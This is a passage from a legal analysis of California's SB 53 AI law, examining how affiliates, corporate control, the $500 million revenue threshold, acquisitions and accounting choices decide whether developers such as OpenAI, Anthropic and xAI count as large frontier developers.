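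The nearest source is California's Corporations Code. Section 150, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 150*, defines a corporation's affiliates in almost the same words as SB 53. Section 160, in FindLaw's *California Code, Corporations Code*, defines control of a corporation as the power, held directly or indirectly, to decide how it is managed and what policies it follows. A stricter test, more than 50% of the voting power, applies to three listed sections. Section 150 is not among them, so whether a company is an affiliate under the Corporations Code depends on the power to run the company, with no set percentage.

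The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 405, as reproduced by Casemine, defines control in nearly the same way, but adds that the power to direct a company may come "through the ownership of voting securities, by contract, or otherwise". Under either definition, a shareholder who has this power but doesn't use it still has control.

Other statutes set percentage thresholds for control. The California Consumer Privacy Act, in the copy published by Prighter, defines control as holding more than 50% of any class of voting shares, controlling the election of a majority of the directors, or having the power to exercise a "controlling influence" over management. In a chapter of California's banking law, the threshold is only 25% of any class of voting shares, though the power to direct management and policies also counts as control (Public.Law, *Financial Code section 1250*). Another section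 of the same code sets the threshold at 35% (Public.Law, *Financial Code section 31038*).

Federal law on bank holding companies has the most detailed rules on control. *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control* (Laster, 2026) surveys them along with dozens of other American definitions of control. A company that holds 25% of any class of a bank's voting shares controls the bank outright. Below that level, the Federal Reserve applies a sliding scale, on which a smaller stake is enough if the shareholder has other sources of influence. At 5% of the votes, it presumes control if one of the shareholder's employees or directors is the other company's chief executive, or if business between the two generates at least 10% of the other company's revenue. At 15%, business worth 2% of revenue is enough. A firm with no shares can also be presumed to control another if a contract lets it direct the other's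 general management.

By contrast, the legislature in Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, decided in 2025 that a stockholder without a majority counts as controlling only with at least a third of the votes and power comparable to a majority owner's.

The table applies these tests to an investor that holds 30% of the votes in each class of a laboratory's shares and fills two of its seven board seats.

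| Test | What is enough for control | The 30% investor |
|---|---|---|
| US securities rules; Corporations Code, general rule | Power to direct management and policies | Depends on the facts |
| Corporations Code, three listed sections | More than 50% of the votes | No |
| Consumer Privacy Act | More than 50% of a voting class, choice of a board majority, or controlling influence | Only if it has a controlling influence |
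| Bank holding law; California banking chapter | 25% of any voting class, or influence or power over management | Yes |
| Financial Code section 31038 | 35% of any voting class, or power to direct | Only if it has the power to direct |
| Delaware's 2025 statute | A majority, or at least a third with power to match | No |

A California court would most likely define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies. SB 53's definition of an affiliate closely follows section 150 of the Corporations Code, and section 160 of the same code defines control that way. A numerical test would also be harder to justify because California uses several. A judge who read a 25% threshold into SB 53 would have to explain why it shouldn't be 35% or 50%, and the act gives no basis for choosing.

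The purpose of the revenue test supports the same reading. Legislators added it "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", according to the California State Assembly's analysis of July 2025. A parent that runs a start-up can pay for its compliance and order it to comply, while a shareholder with no say in the business might do neither.

Laster's survey gives this reading some support. He finds that every statute he examined defines control by practical power, sometimes with a percentage added as a presumption or a shortcut, and that the US Supreme Court twice refused in the 1930s to require a minimum of one third. But he is a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery and has decided cases using the broader view of control, which Delaware's legislature has since rejected. He also chose statutes that protect investors, depositors and policyholders from the people in charge. SB 53 uses control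 to measure a developer's size, so the consensus he found applies to it only in part.

The power test can leave developers uncertain, because it depends on facts that people can dispute. In banking, the Federal Reserve can hold a hearing and issue a final order on whether one company has a controlling influence over another (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023). SB 53 has no equivalent procedure, so a developer must work out for itself who its affiliates are, and may learn that it was wrong only when the Attorney General sues.

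### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

The best-known laboratories have complicated owners, but for most of them the complications don't affect the result.

Google DeepMind is the simplest case. Google bought the British company DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with the Google Brain team in 2023, and Alphabet owns Google. Alphabet is therefore an affiliate under every test in the table. That would matter if a court decided that the developer of a Gemini model was a subsidiary with few outside customers, because Alphabet's hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue would put the subsidiary in the upper tier. If Google is the developer, its own revenue is well over $500 million.

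OpenAI's nonprofit foundation controls the company but is not its largest shareholder. The American Bazaar put the foundation's stake at 26%, and Fortune (2025) put Microsoft's at 27%. OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, and its chair, Taylor (2025), wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit". The foundation's power comes from its control over the company's board. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes this control, along with a veto over new model releases. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the foundation was still in control in December 2026.

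The foundation is therefore an affiliate under the power test. Microsoft probably is not, because it cannot direct OpenAI while someone else controls the board. But if Microsoft's 27% stake in October 2025 consisted of voting shares, it exceeded the 25% threshold in bank holding law, and Microsoft would be an affiliate under that test. OpenAI's tier is the same either way, because its own revenue is many times $500 million.

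Anthropic has separated financial stakes from voting power more thoroughly. *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that generally elects a majority of the board. A company belonging to the co-founders gets 50.1% of the votes on other matters that go to stockholders generally. Each could count as a controller, the trust because it chooses most of the directors and the founders' company because it has most of the votes on those other matters.

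Amazon and Google, which have put billions into Anthropic, control it on none of these tests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports those projected stakes, which add up to 28.4% of the company, but they consist of shares that generally carry no vote. (The final percentages will differ a little. The projection assumed a sale of 825 million shares, and Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the offering had closed at 1.127 billion.)

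Anthropic's commercial ties to Amazon and Google are closer than its voting ties to them. EconoTimes reports that about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud providers' marketplaces, which bill the customers and pass on the money after fees. If Amazon or Google held even 5% of the votes, that much business could count as a sign of control under the Federal Reserve's scale. Anthropic's tier would still not change, because its own revenue is far above the $500 million threshold.

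### Large investors in small laboratories

The choice of test matters most for a young laboratory with a rich investor. Suppose the investor in the table has $100 billion in annual revenue and the laboratory has $40 million. If the investor is an affiliate, their combined revenue is about 200 times the $500 million threshold, which makes the laboratory a large frontier developer. If the investor is not an affiliate, the laboratory's $40 million falls far below the threshold.

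A major investor is an affiliate under SB 53 if it can direct the laboratory, but a large stake alone does not make it one. The law does not mention investors, and its definition of an affiliate does not depend on the size of an investment. Someone who puts $10 billion into non-voting shares may control nothing, while someone who put in $5 million at the start and kept 60% of the votes controls the company. The law firm Steptoe tells clients that affiliates "potentially" include major investors, and the qualification is important because the warning is right only for investors with control.

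Most cases will depend on the investment contract. Venture investors commonly get board seats and vetoes over certain decisions, such as selling the company. A veto lets the investor stop a decision, but the power to direct management usually means being able to make one, so a court applying the Corporations Code would probably find that an ordinary set of vetoes does not amount to control. If the investor can also block the annual budget, the hiring of executives and any new line of business, management can do little without its consent, and the argument that the investor has control becomes much stronger.

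The Federal Reserve's rules draw this line in detail, and a court could use them as a guide even without adopting the 25% test. According to Laster, a right to block mergers, approve senior appointments or limit the company's activities counts as a restriction on management. A right to receive financial reports, be consulted occasionally or buy enough new shares to keep the same percentage stake does not.

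A backer might also supply all the laboratory's chips and could halt its work by withdrawing them. Rule 405's phrase "by contract, or otherwise" is broad enough for a lawyer to call that control. California's banking chapter excludes power that comes from a commercial contract for goods or non-management services, and the same exclusion seems sensible for SB 53. Otherwise a cloud company would become an affiliate of every laboratory that depended on it, and almost any developer could enter the upper tier by renting chips.

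Some investors control the laboratories they fund. For example, a private equity fund that buys 70% of a laboratory is its parent. If the fund also has majority stakes in a hotel chain and a chemicals company, those are the laboratory's sister companies, and their revenue counts toward the $500 million test.

The treatment of joint ventures is less clear. Suppose two companies, with revenues of $300 million and $250 million, each own half of a laboratory with revenue of $40 million. If both control it, the total is $590 million. If only one does, the total is $340 million or $290 million, and the laboratory is in the lower tier. Each owner can block the other, so a court might say that they control the laboratory jointly or that neither controls it alone. A shareholders' agreement that gives one owner the deciding vote would settle the question.

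### One person with several companies

A "person" can also be an individual, so two companies controlled by the same individual are under common control, even if neither owns a share in the other. If a founder controls a laboratory with $40 million in revenue and a trucking firm with $480 million, the laboratory is a large frontier developer because their combined revenue is $520 million.

Legislators probably included sister companies in SB 53 deliberately. The law counts them as affiliates even if they have nothing in common except their controller. The affiliate rule in the Consumer Privacy Act is narrower. It covers only a company that controls a business or that the business controls, and only if the two share a brand and consumers' data. California's political ethics rules are similarly broad to SB 53. One of them, in a copy kept by GreenInfo Network, treats businesses as related if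 "the same person or persons together direct or control" each of them. Another, from the state's Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), links businesses that have shared management and control.

Holding the same job at two companies is a weaker connection. Read very literally, the definition of control would cover every chief executive, because they direct management every day. California's banking chapter provides that nobody controls a company solely by being its director, officer or employee. SB 53 has no such exclusion, but a court would probably read one into it, because a chief executive whom the board can dismiss at any time doesn't have the kind of power the definition is about.

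Elon Musk's companies show how control can be disputed. In 2024 a Delaware judge found that Musk controlled Tesla for the purposes of a decision about his pay, although he held only about 22% of the shares. Laster counts the case among the decisions whose critics helped bring about Delaware's stricter 2025 definition. Under the judge's reasoning, Tesla could be a sister company of xAI, Musk's AI company. Under the 2025 definition it would not be, because Musk held less than a third of Tesla's shares.

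The question hardly matters for xAI now. It bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX then went public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). xAI's own sales of AI services in 2025 may well have been below $500 million, but X and SpaceX each had revenue well above that. xAI is probably the only large American laboratory whose tier has depended on its affiliates.

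DeepSeek is a less obvious case. Liang Wenfeng co-founded High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund manager, and set up DeepSeek in 2023 with its money. If he controls both, they are sisters and High-Flyer's revenue counts. Fund managers often charge 1% of the money they manage and 20% of the profits. On those terms, a firm managing $8 billion earns $80 million a year in basic fees and needs another $420 million to reach the line, which takes profits of

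$420 million ÷ 0.20 = $2.1 billion

or a return of about 26%. If DeepSeek's own sales were negligible and High-Flyer were roughly that size, DeepSeek's tier in any year would depend on how well the fund had traded the year before.

High-Flyer's revenue matters only if DeepSeek is a frontier developer. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. To qualify, DeepSeek would need to have trained, or be training, a much larger model.

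### Acquisitions and spin-offs

The revenue test uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, but SB 53 does not make clear whether to count the affiliates a developer has now or those it had that year. The two sets of affiliates differ whenever a developer changes owners.

Two hypothetical cases involve a laboratory that has trained a frontier model and earns $40 million a year, and a company that earns $5 billion a year. In the first, the company buys the laboratory on 1 March 2027. In the second, the company has owned the laboratory for years and sells it to independent investors on that date.

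| Event on 1 March 2027 | If today's affiliates count | If last year's affiliates count |
|---|---|---|
| The company buys the laboratory | Large from 1 March 2027 | Large from 1 January 2028 |
| The company sells the laboratory | No longer large from 1 March 2027 | Large until the end of 2027, and perhaps through 2028 |

The laboratory's status in 2028 is in doubt because it was an affiliate for the first two months of 2027. Even if only those months count, two twelfths of $5 billion is about $833 million, which is still above the $500 million threshold.

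The wording slightly favours taking the companies that are a developer's affiliates now and adding their revenue from the preceding year to its own. SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person "controlling" or "controlled by" another, which describes a present relationship, and only the revenue is in the past tense. The opposing argument is that "together with its affiliates collectively had" describes a group that existed in the preceding year, because a developer cannot have earned revenue together with a company that was not yet its affiliate.

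Counting a developer's current affiliates also fits the purpose of the revenue test better in acquisitions, because a start-up is no longer small once a rich company buys it. But the heavier duties would then apply immediately, because SB 53 gives a newly large developer no grace period to write its framework. A careful buyer would therefore have one ready before the purchase closed.

Spin-offs are harder to classify. If only current affiliates count, a corporate group could sell its laboratory the week before a risky release and free it from the heavier duties. Counting last year's affiliates would prevent this for at least the rest of the year. But it would also keep a truly independent start-up under those duties because of its former parent's revenue, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of sparing smaller companies. If a court suspected a sham sale, it could more simply keep the laboratory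 under the heavier duties by finding that the seller still controlled it.

SpaceX's purchase of xAI shows how the choice might matter. If current affiliates count, SpaceX's 2025 revenue counted toward xAI's total from February 2026, but if last year's affiliates count, it did so only if Musk already controlled both companies in 2025. xAI met the revenue test on either reading, because it already owned X before the purchase and X's revenue was enough.

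### Pooled revenue and separate compute

SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's but does not expressly add their compute. The definition of a large frontier developer refers to the developer "together with its affiliates". The definition of a frontier developer refers only to the compute that "the person" has used or intends to use, and the rule for counting compute refers to later changes that "the developer" makes, without mentioning affiliates.

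Imagine a group with $20 billion in revenue and two AI subsidiaries. One pretrains a model with 7 × 10^25 operations. The other takes the model over and adds 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The total is

7 × 10^25 + 5 × 10^25 = 1.2 × 10^26

so the finished model has had more than enough training to be a frontier model. On a literal reading, nobody is responsible for it. Neither subsidiary has used more than 10^26 operations, so neither is a frontier developer, and the group's $20 billion never comes into the calculation.

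A strong argument supports the literal reading. Legislators included affiliates two definitions later, and courts usually assume that such a difference in wording is deliberate. The company could also argue that it should not have to guess at an unwritten rule when a law carries penalties.

The state would respond by pointing to the instruction to construe the act liberally. The group designed one model and trained it according to one plan, and it falls outside the act only because different subsidiaries carried out different stages of the work. Many groups split work between subsidiaries for reasons unrelated to SB 53, such as tax or where their researchers live, so the literal reading could exempt a dangerous model even when the group wasn't trying to avoid the act.

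A court could avoid choosing between these positions by looking at the parent. If the parent ordered and paid for both stages, it has arguably initiated the training and used all 1.2 × 10^26 operations through its subsidiaries, much as a customer may use compute through a contractor. The parent would then be a frontier developer itself, and its revenue would make it a large frontier developer. This is the better route because it follows the definition's wording, "the person", and does not add affiliates to a definition that omits them. It works only if the parent directed both stages. If the second subsidiary chose on its own to build on its sister's finished model, it is in the same position as an unrelated developer who modifies an open-weight model.

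Under the cumulative reading of the compute rule, a company that modifies a model also counts the original developer's computing operations. This would close the gap by making the second subsidiary a frontier developer, but it would also make the hotel chain that fine-tunes someone else's model a frontier developer. One drawback of reading "the person" to exclude trivial modifiers is that it leaves the gap involving the two subsidiaries open.

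### Evasion through corporate structure

Critics of rules based on a company's size say that such rules encourage companies to restructure to avoid them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) addresses this objection because it could undermine the paper's own proposal to regulate developers according to their spending on AI research. A developer could divide that spending among several companies so that none reached the threshold.

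Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts have long dealt with this kind of manoeuvre, and give four examples. Under *veil piercing*, a court disregards the legal separation between a company and its owner. In *substantive consolidation*, a bankruptcy court combines the assets and debts of related companies. The *integrated enterprise* test in employment law treats several companies as one employer, and banking regulators apply common-control tests. They expect these tools to work even better on AI developers, because only five to ten American firms are at the frontier and evasion would be easy to spot.

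The simplest version of the scheme, moving a group's sales into one company and its laboratory into another, already fails under SB 53 because the affiliate rule counts both companies' revenue. The borrowed doctrines would mainly be needed for compute.

Veil piercing is a remedy for abuse. A California court must find that the companies have no real separate existence and that treating them as separate would produce an unfair result, and judges are reluctant to do so. A court would probably not pierce the veil between two subsidiaries with their own staff, accounts and directors. Substantive consolidation is a bankruptcy doctrine and is only an analogy here.

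The integrated enterprise test fits much better. American courts have used it to add up the employees of related companies when a discrimination law applies only to employers above a certain size, a problem very similar to adding up operations. They look at whether the companies share operations, management, control over staff and ownership. Two subsidiaries that train one model in sequence, with shared researchers and the same boss, would look like a single enterprise on all four. But courts developed the doctrine for employment statutes, and a California court would be extending it to a new field.

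The claim that evasion would be obvious is less convincing for SB 53, because the state has no register of developers and no power to inspect them. Outsiders can study Anthropic's voting structure because the company had to publish a prospectus, but a private laboratory's shareholder agreements and the way it divides training runs among subsidiaries are normally confidential.

A rich company can also openly keep its revenue out of the calculation by funding a laboratory without controlling it. It can take non-voting shares, license the resulting models and sell the laboratory its chips, while the founders keep the votes and choose the board. If the founders actually run the laboratory, there is little basis for veil piercing or the integrated enterprise test, because the companies are separate in practice as well as in legal form. The laboratory could spend $5 billion of the investor's money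 on training and still count only its own $40 million in sales.

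## How the $500 million in gross revenue is counted

A frontier developer must add its affiliates' "annual gross revenues" to its own and compare the total with $500 million. The full text of the act, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), doesn't define that phrase or specify an accounting method. For a company near the threshold, the choice of method can determine whether it counts as a large frontier developer.

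### What counts as revenue

Gross revenue is counted before costs, so a laboratory that earns $510 million from customers and spends $3 billion on chips still exceeds the $500 million threshold. For Anthropic, the test uses its 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, not its operating loss of $8.06 billion. Both figures come from Dina (2026), *'We must pay Google the difference'*, which relays Reuters' reporting on a draft prospectus.

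Revenue from every line of business counts. A developer that earns $450 million from video games and $60 million from a chatbot has $510 million in gross revenue. The text doesn't limit the test to sales in California, so a developer that earns $490 million in Europe and $20 million in California also has $510 million. The law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) reads the act as covering companies based outside the state if they make their models available to users there.

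A foreign developer has to convert its revenue into dollars, and SB 53 does not set an exchange rate. Revenue of 3.6 billion yuan is $507 million at 7.1 yuan to the dollar but $493 million at 7.3. American accountants generally use the average rate over the year, and a court would probably accept that.

Gross revenue must exceed $500 million, a threshold that is not indexed to inflation. If prices rise by 3% a year, $500 million in ten years' time will be worth about $372 million in today's money, so the test will gradually cover smaller companies. California's Consumer Privacy Act uses almost the same wording for a $25 million threshold, but it requires regular adjustments for inflation, which raised the figure to $26.625 million in 2025. The California Department of Technology must review SB 53's definition every year from 2027 and recommend changes if necessary, according to Mayer Brown's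 *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025).

Revenue is money customers pay for a product, so it excludes money that investors lend or pay for shares. Anthropic had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026 and raised $65 billion from investors in a single round in late May, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). It then raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, CBS News reported. Of these amounts, only the $16.3 billion counts towards the revenue test. A company's valuation doesn't count either, because it is an estimate of what the shares are worth, not money the company has received.

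It is less clear whether interest on invested money counts. A laboratory with no sales and $13 billion in the bank would earn $520 million a year in interest at 4%. An ordinary company's accounts normally show interest separately from revenue, but federal tax rules that classify companies by size include it in "gross receipts". The accounting meaning fits SB 53 better, because the act refers to revenues rather than receipts. The state could still argue that "gross" includes every kind of income.

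Whether grants and gifts count as revenue can also depend on who receives them. Businesses often record a government grant as other income or as a reduction in costs, so it may never appear as revenue. A nonprofit normally records an unconditional gift as revenue. A $600 million donation could therefore put a nonprofit laboratory in the upper tier, while a company would not enter that tier because investors bought $600 million of its shares.

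### Annualised revenue and the calendar year

AI companies usually announce *annualised* revenue, which projects recent sales over a whole year. *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023* (Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati) defines annualised revenue, often called the run rate, as the past month's revenue multiplied by 12. For a growing company, this figure is higher than its actual revenue over the past year.

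SB 53 counts revenue for a whole year, which can differ greatly from annualised revenue. OpenAI's revenue for the whole of 2025 was $13.1 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *As Costs Mount, OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win*. Its annualised revenue at the end of 2025 was $21.4 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports* (2026). Both figures originally came from unnamed sources.

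SB 53 counts the revenue a developer "had" in the preceding calendar year, which suggests that a new company's revenue for part of a year should not be scaled up to a full year. On that reading, a laboratory that made its first sale in September and earned $300 million by the end of December would fall below the $500 million threshold. The state could argue that the word "annual" calls for scaling up, which would raise the laboratory's figure to $900 million. The federal rules that decide which firms are small businesses do scale up a new firm's receipts in this way.

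The test uses the calendar year, which differs from many companies' financial years. Steptoe wrongly describes the test as covering "the preceding fiscal year", which could mislead a company whose accounts run from July to June. If such a company earns $150 million in the first half of 2026, $250 million in the second half and $350 million in the first half of 2027, its revenue is $600 million for the financial year to June 2027 but $400 million for calendar 2026. It therefore remains in the lower tier throughout 2027.

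### From launch to the upper tier and back

Suppose a laboratory has trained a frontier model, has no affiliates with revenue and launches its first product in February 2027. Its sales grow every month until December and then stay level.

| Month | Revenue that month | Total for the calendar year so far | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | $1m | $1m | $12m |
| March | $4m | $5m | $48m |
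| April | $9m | $14m | $108m |
| May | $15m | $29m | $180m |
| June | $23m | $52m | $276m |
| July | $32m | $84m | $384m |
| August | $42m | $126m | $504m |
| September | $54m | $180m | $648m |
| October | $68m | $248m | $816m |
| November | $82m | $330m | $984m |
| December | $100m | $430m | $1.2bn |
| January 2028 | $100m | $100m | $1.2bn |
| February | $100m | $200m | $1.2bn |
| March | $100m | $300m | $1.2bn |
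| April | $100m | $400m | $1.2bn |
| May | $100m | $500m | $1.2bn |
| June | $100m | $600m | $1.2bn |
| July to December | $100m each month | $1.2bn by December | $1.2bn |

The laboratory is in the lower tier for all of 2028 because it earned $430 million in 2027. It becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029. By then its annualised revenue has been above $500 million for about 16 months, since August 2027. Its actual revenue over the previous 12 months passed $500 million at the end of January 2028, when it reached $530 million, but under the calendar-year test its status doesn't change for another 11 months.

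The delay can be longer. A laboratory that starts selling on 1 February 2027 and earns a steady $45 million a month has annualised revenue of $540 million from the start. But it earns only $495 million in 2027 (11 × $45 million), so it doesn't become a large frontier developer until January 2029, 23 months after launch.

During the delay, the laboratory in the table could release a new frontier model in March 2028 with a transparency report that contained only product information. From 1 January 2029, it would need a frontier AI framework that applied to that model. But it would not have to add a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments to the March 2028 report, because that duty arises only when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model.

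Anthropic's revenue followed a similar path. Dina reports that it grew 12-fold to nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, which implies about $380 million in 2024. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, annualised revenue was already about $1 billion at the start of 2025 and reached about $9 billion by the end. If SB 53 had applied that year, and no affiliate's revenue had made up the shortfall, Anthropic would have been in the lower tier until 31 December 2025.

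Under the calendar-year test, revenue earned during a year cannot change a developer's tier until the next year, which helps developers plan. A developer planning a training run in March can know whether it will count as a large developer when it releases the model that September. However, the new tier applies from 1 January, before most companies have finished their December accounts, so a developer with revenue close to $500 million may be subject to the heavier duties for several weeks before it knows.

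The same delay applies when revenue falls. Suppose the laboratory's revenue drops to $480 million in 2029. It remains large throughout 2029, because it earned $1.2 billion in 2028, and returns to the lower tier on 1 January 2030. Its models are the same, but it no longer has to maintain a framework or send the state summaries of its internal-use assessments. If it earns $510 million in 2030, it will be large again in 2031.

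If a company in this position leaves its old framework online but no longer follows it, it could violate the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which still applies to it. Returning to the lower tier probably doesn't excuse earlier violations. The penalty applies to a large frontier developer that "fails" to do what the act requires, and the natural time to judge the developer's size is when it fails.

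### Sales through partners and within a group

Two companies with identical sales can report different revenue. Many customers buy access to a model through a cloud provider, which keeps part of the price. If a customer pays $100 and the provider keeps $20, the developer might record revenue of $100 and a cost of $20, or revenue of only $80.

OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue from partner sales differently, which caused confusion in autumn 2026. Anthropic records the full price of sales through cloud partners, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. News outlets reported in September that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $70 billion, but Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, found that it was $50 billion. The higher figure came from information shared with investors, who wanted a number comparable with Anthropic's.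 Mills reports that both methods comply with generally accepted accounting principles, the standard American rules.

The choice depends on whether the laboratory is the *principal* or an *agent* in the sale. A principal, broadly, controls the service and is responsible for delivering it, and it records the full price. An agent helps someone else make the sale and records only its share. The accounting professor Francine McKenna says in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, partly because their customer contracts differ.

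The effect of the accounting method varies between companies. Restating OpenAI's partner sales in full raised its revenue figure by 40%. Deducting the cloud providers' share from Anthropic's revenue would reduce it by only about 6% to 10%, according to a source quoted by Axios. Since about 44% of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, this implies that the providers keep between 14% and 23% of those sales on average. Both companies are so far above $500 million that the choice of method could not change their tier.

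The state could argue that a smaller developer's "gross" revenues must include the full price, because the provider's share is a cost of making the sale. The developer would answer that the provider's money was never its revenue, so there is nothing to deduct. A court would probably accept the method in the developer's regular accounts if it complied with accounting standards and the developer hadn't changed it to avoid the act. This approach would be simple to apply, but it could put two developers in different tiers even if their customers paid the same amount.

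SB 53 does not expressly require developers to leave out sales between affiliates when they count revenue. A parent company leaves these sales out of the accounts it publishes for its whole group, because they bring in no money from outside. SB 53 refers to the revenue that a developer and its affiliates "collectively" had, which could mean the group's revenue from outsiders or the sum of each company's own revenue, including sales to other affiliates.

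Suppose a laboratory sells $200 million of services directly. Customers pay another $200 million for its model through a cloud provider, which is not an affiliate and keeps 20%, or $40 million. The laboratory's parent earns $120 million from outside customers and pays the laboratory $30 million to use the model in its own products. The group's total depends on both choices:

| | Leave out the parent's $30m payment | Count the parent's $30m payment |
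|---|---|---|
| Record only the laboratory's share of partner sales | $480m: lower tier | $510m: upper tier |
| Record partner sales in full | $520m: upper tier | $550m: upper tier |

Starting from $480 million, either change is enough to make the laboratory a large frontier developer.

The revenue test is better read as excluding sales between a developer and its affiliates. Otherwise, if a developer sold model access to a sales subsidiary for $250 million and the subsidiary resold it to customers for $300 million, the group would have $550 million in revenue even though customers had paid only $300 million. The word "collectively" suggests a single total for the group, and the federal small-business rules, which also combine affiliates' receipts, exclude sales between them. The argument for counting these sales is that each company's gross revenues include all its sales, and the Legislature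 wrote no exception.

A parent and its subsidiaries may already have combined accounts, but two companies that belong to the same individual often don't, so someone would have to compare their books to exclude the sales between them. If a cloud provider is an affiliate of the laboratory, the choice between full and partial recording usually doesn't matter, because the group has received the customer's full $100.

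### Who knows a developer's revenue

The state keeps no register of developers, so each one decides for itself whether it is large. Developers do not have to declare their tier or send the state their accounts. The only similar declaration is for developers that choose to meet the incident-reporting rules by following an approved federal standard. A developer that publishes a framework is probably large, but one that doesn't could have too little revenue, have models below the compute threshold or be breaking the law.

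Outsiders can check the revenue of a company listed on an American stock exchange fairly easily, because it must publish audited annual accounts, though they may have to add up quarterly figures if its financial year doesn't match the calendar year. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus gave the public its first detailed look at the company's finances (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), almost ten months after SB 53 took effect.

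Private laboratories don't have to publish accounts. OpenAI gave its corrected figure to investors, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026), and the public learned of it through the press. Reuters could not verify the earlier report of $21.4 billion. OpenAI is large enough that these errors don't affect whether it passes the $500 million test. But if a private laboratory earned $400 million and the press overstated its revenue by the same 40%, the published figure would be $560 million, which is over the threshold.

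In a penalty case, the Attorney General would have to prove that the developer's revenue exceeded $500 million. The office can subpoena business records under its general investigative powers, but it needs some reason to investigate. An honest mistake about revenue is not a complete defence, because the act's good-faith exception covers only statements. A developer that wrongly believed its revenue was below the threshold has still violated the act if it failed to publish a framework, although a court might set a low penalty.

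Employees could alert the state, but those who know the company's revenue usually work in finance, and SB 53's special whistleblower protections don't cover them. The protections do cover safety engineers, who may know that the company has no framework without knowing that its gross revenue was $520 million last year.

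## Where the $500 million line came from and who has adopted it

On 8 July 2025, SB 53 had no revenue test. On 16 July, in an Assembly committee, Wiener agreed to a $100 million threshold, and by 2 September the figure was $500 million. The lighter tier for developers below the threshold followed on 5 September.

### From the cost of a model to the size of a company

SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Newsom vetoed, based its dollar threshold on a model's training cost instead of the developer's revenue. It covered a model only if training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in 2025, had a similar spending condition.

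A company can meet a cost test without meeting a revenue test. Suppose a start-up with no customers raises $400 million from investors and spends $150 million of it on a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations. SB 1047 would have covered its model in full, while under SB 53 the company has only the lighter duties.

SB 53 was largely a whistleblower bill until July 2025, when Wiener added transparency rules. These rules included no dollar figure, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) pointed out at the time. They defined a "large developer" as anyone who had "trained, or initiated the training of" a single foundation model using more than 10^26 operations.

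The drafters apparently thought the compute test alone would limit the bill to rich companies. One of the bill's findings stated that 10^26 operations "captures only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars" on their models. Senator Scott Wiener's press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, likewise promised that the bill would cover only a small number of well-resourced companies.

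At the Assembly privacy committee's hearing on 16 July, Wiener accepted a second condition, annual gross revenues above $100 million. The same amendments deleted the finding about highly resourced developers. The $100 million figure came from Anthropic, and the California State Assembly's July analysis cites the proposal for transparency rules that the company had published on 7 July. The analysis contains no estimate of how many developers the threshold would exclude, or of what compliance would cost them.

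The increase to $500 million seems to predate the large package of amendments made on 5 September. The California Legislature's (2025) floor analysis of the 2 September text already gives the higher figure. That text still had only one class of covered company, so a developer below the threshold had none of the transparency duties.

The 5 September amendments split covered developers into two classes. A "frontier developer" only has to meet the compute threshold, while a "large frontier developer" must also have had revenues "in excess of $500 million", including those of its affiliates. The table shows how each draft treats three companies that have no affiliates and have each trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations.

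| Version of SB 53 | $40m in revenue | $300m in revenue | $2bn in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July 2025 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| With the committee's amendments of 16 July | No transparency duties | Covered | Covered |
| 2 September | No transparency duties | No transparency duties | Covered |
| 5 September, the version that became law | Lighter duties | Lighter duties | Heavier duties |

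The September amendments raised the revenue line from $100 million to $500 million, but they also added duties for smaller developers. They first relieved mid-sized developers of the heavier duties, including the company with $300 million, whose position the July amendments had not changed. Three days later, on 5 September, legislators gave every developer above 10^26 operations a short list of basic duties. This added duties for the company with $40 million, which had been outside the transparency rules since July.

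Another change made on 5 September, which limited developers' duties to frontier models, may have mattered more than the revenue figure. Under the July text, a company that trained one model with more than 10^26 operations became a large developer, and its duties then covered its other foundation models too, although it could leave some out of its safety protocol if it explained why. Anthropic has since disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Under the July text, it would have had to publish transparency reports on those models too.

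The changes were so extensive that the Assembly sent the bill back to the committee for a second hearing on 11 September, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The Assembly passed the bill the next day by 45 votes to 7.

### The reasons given

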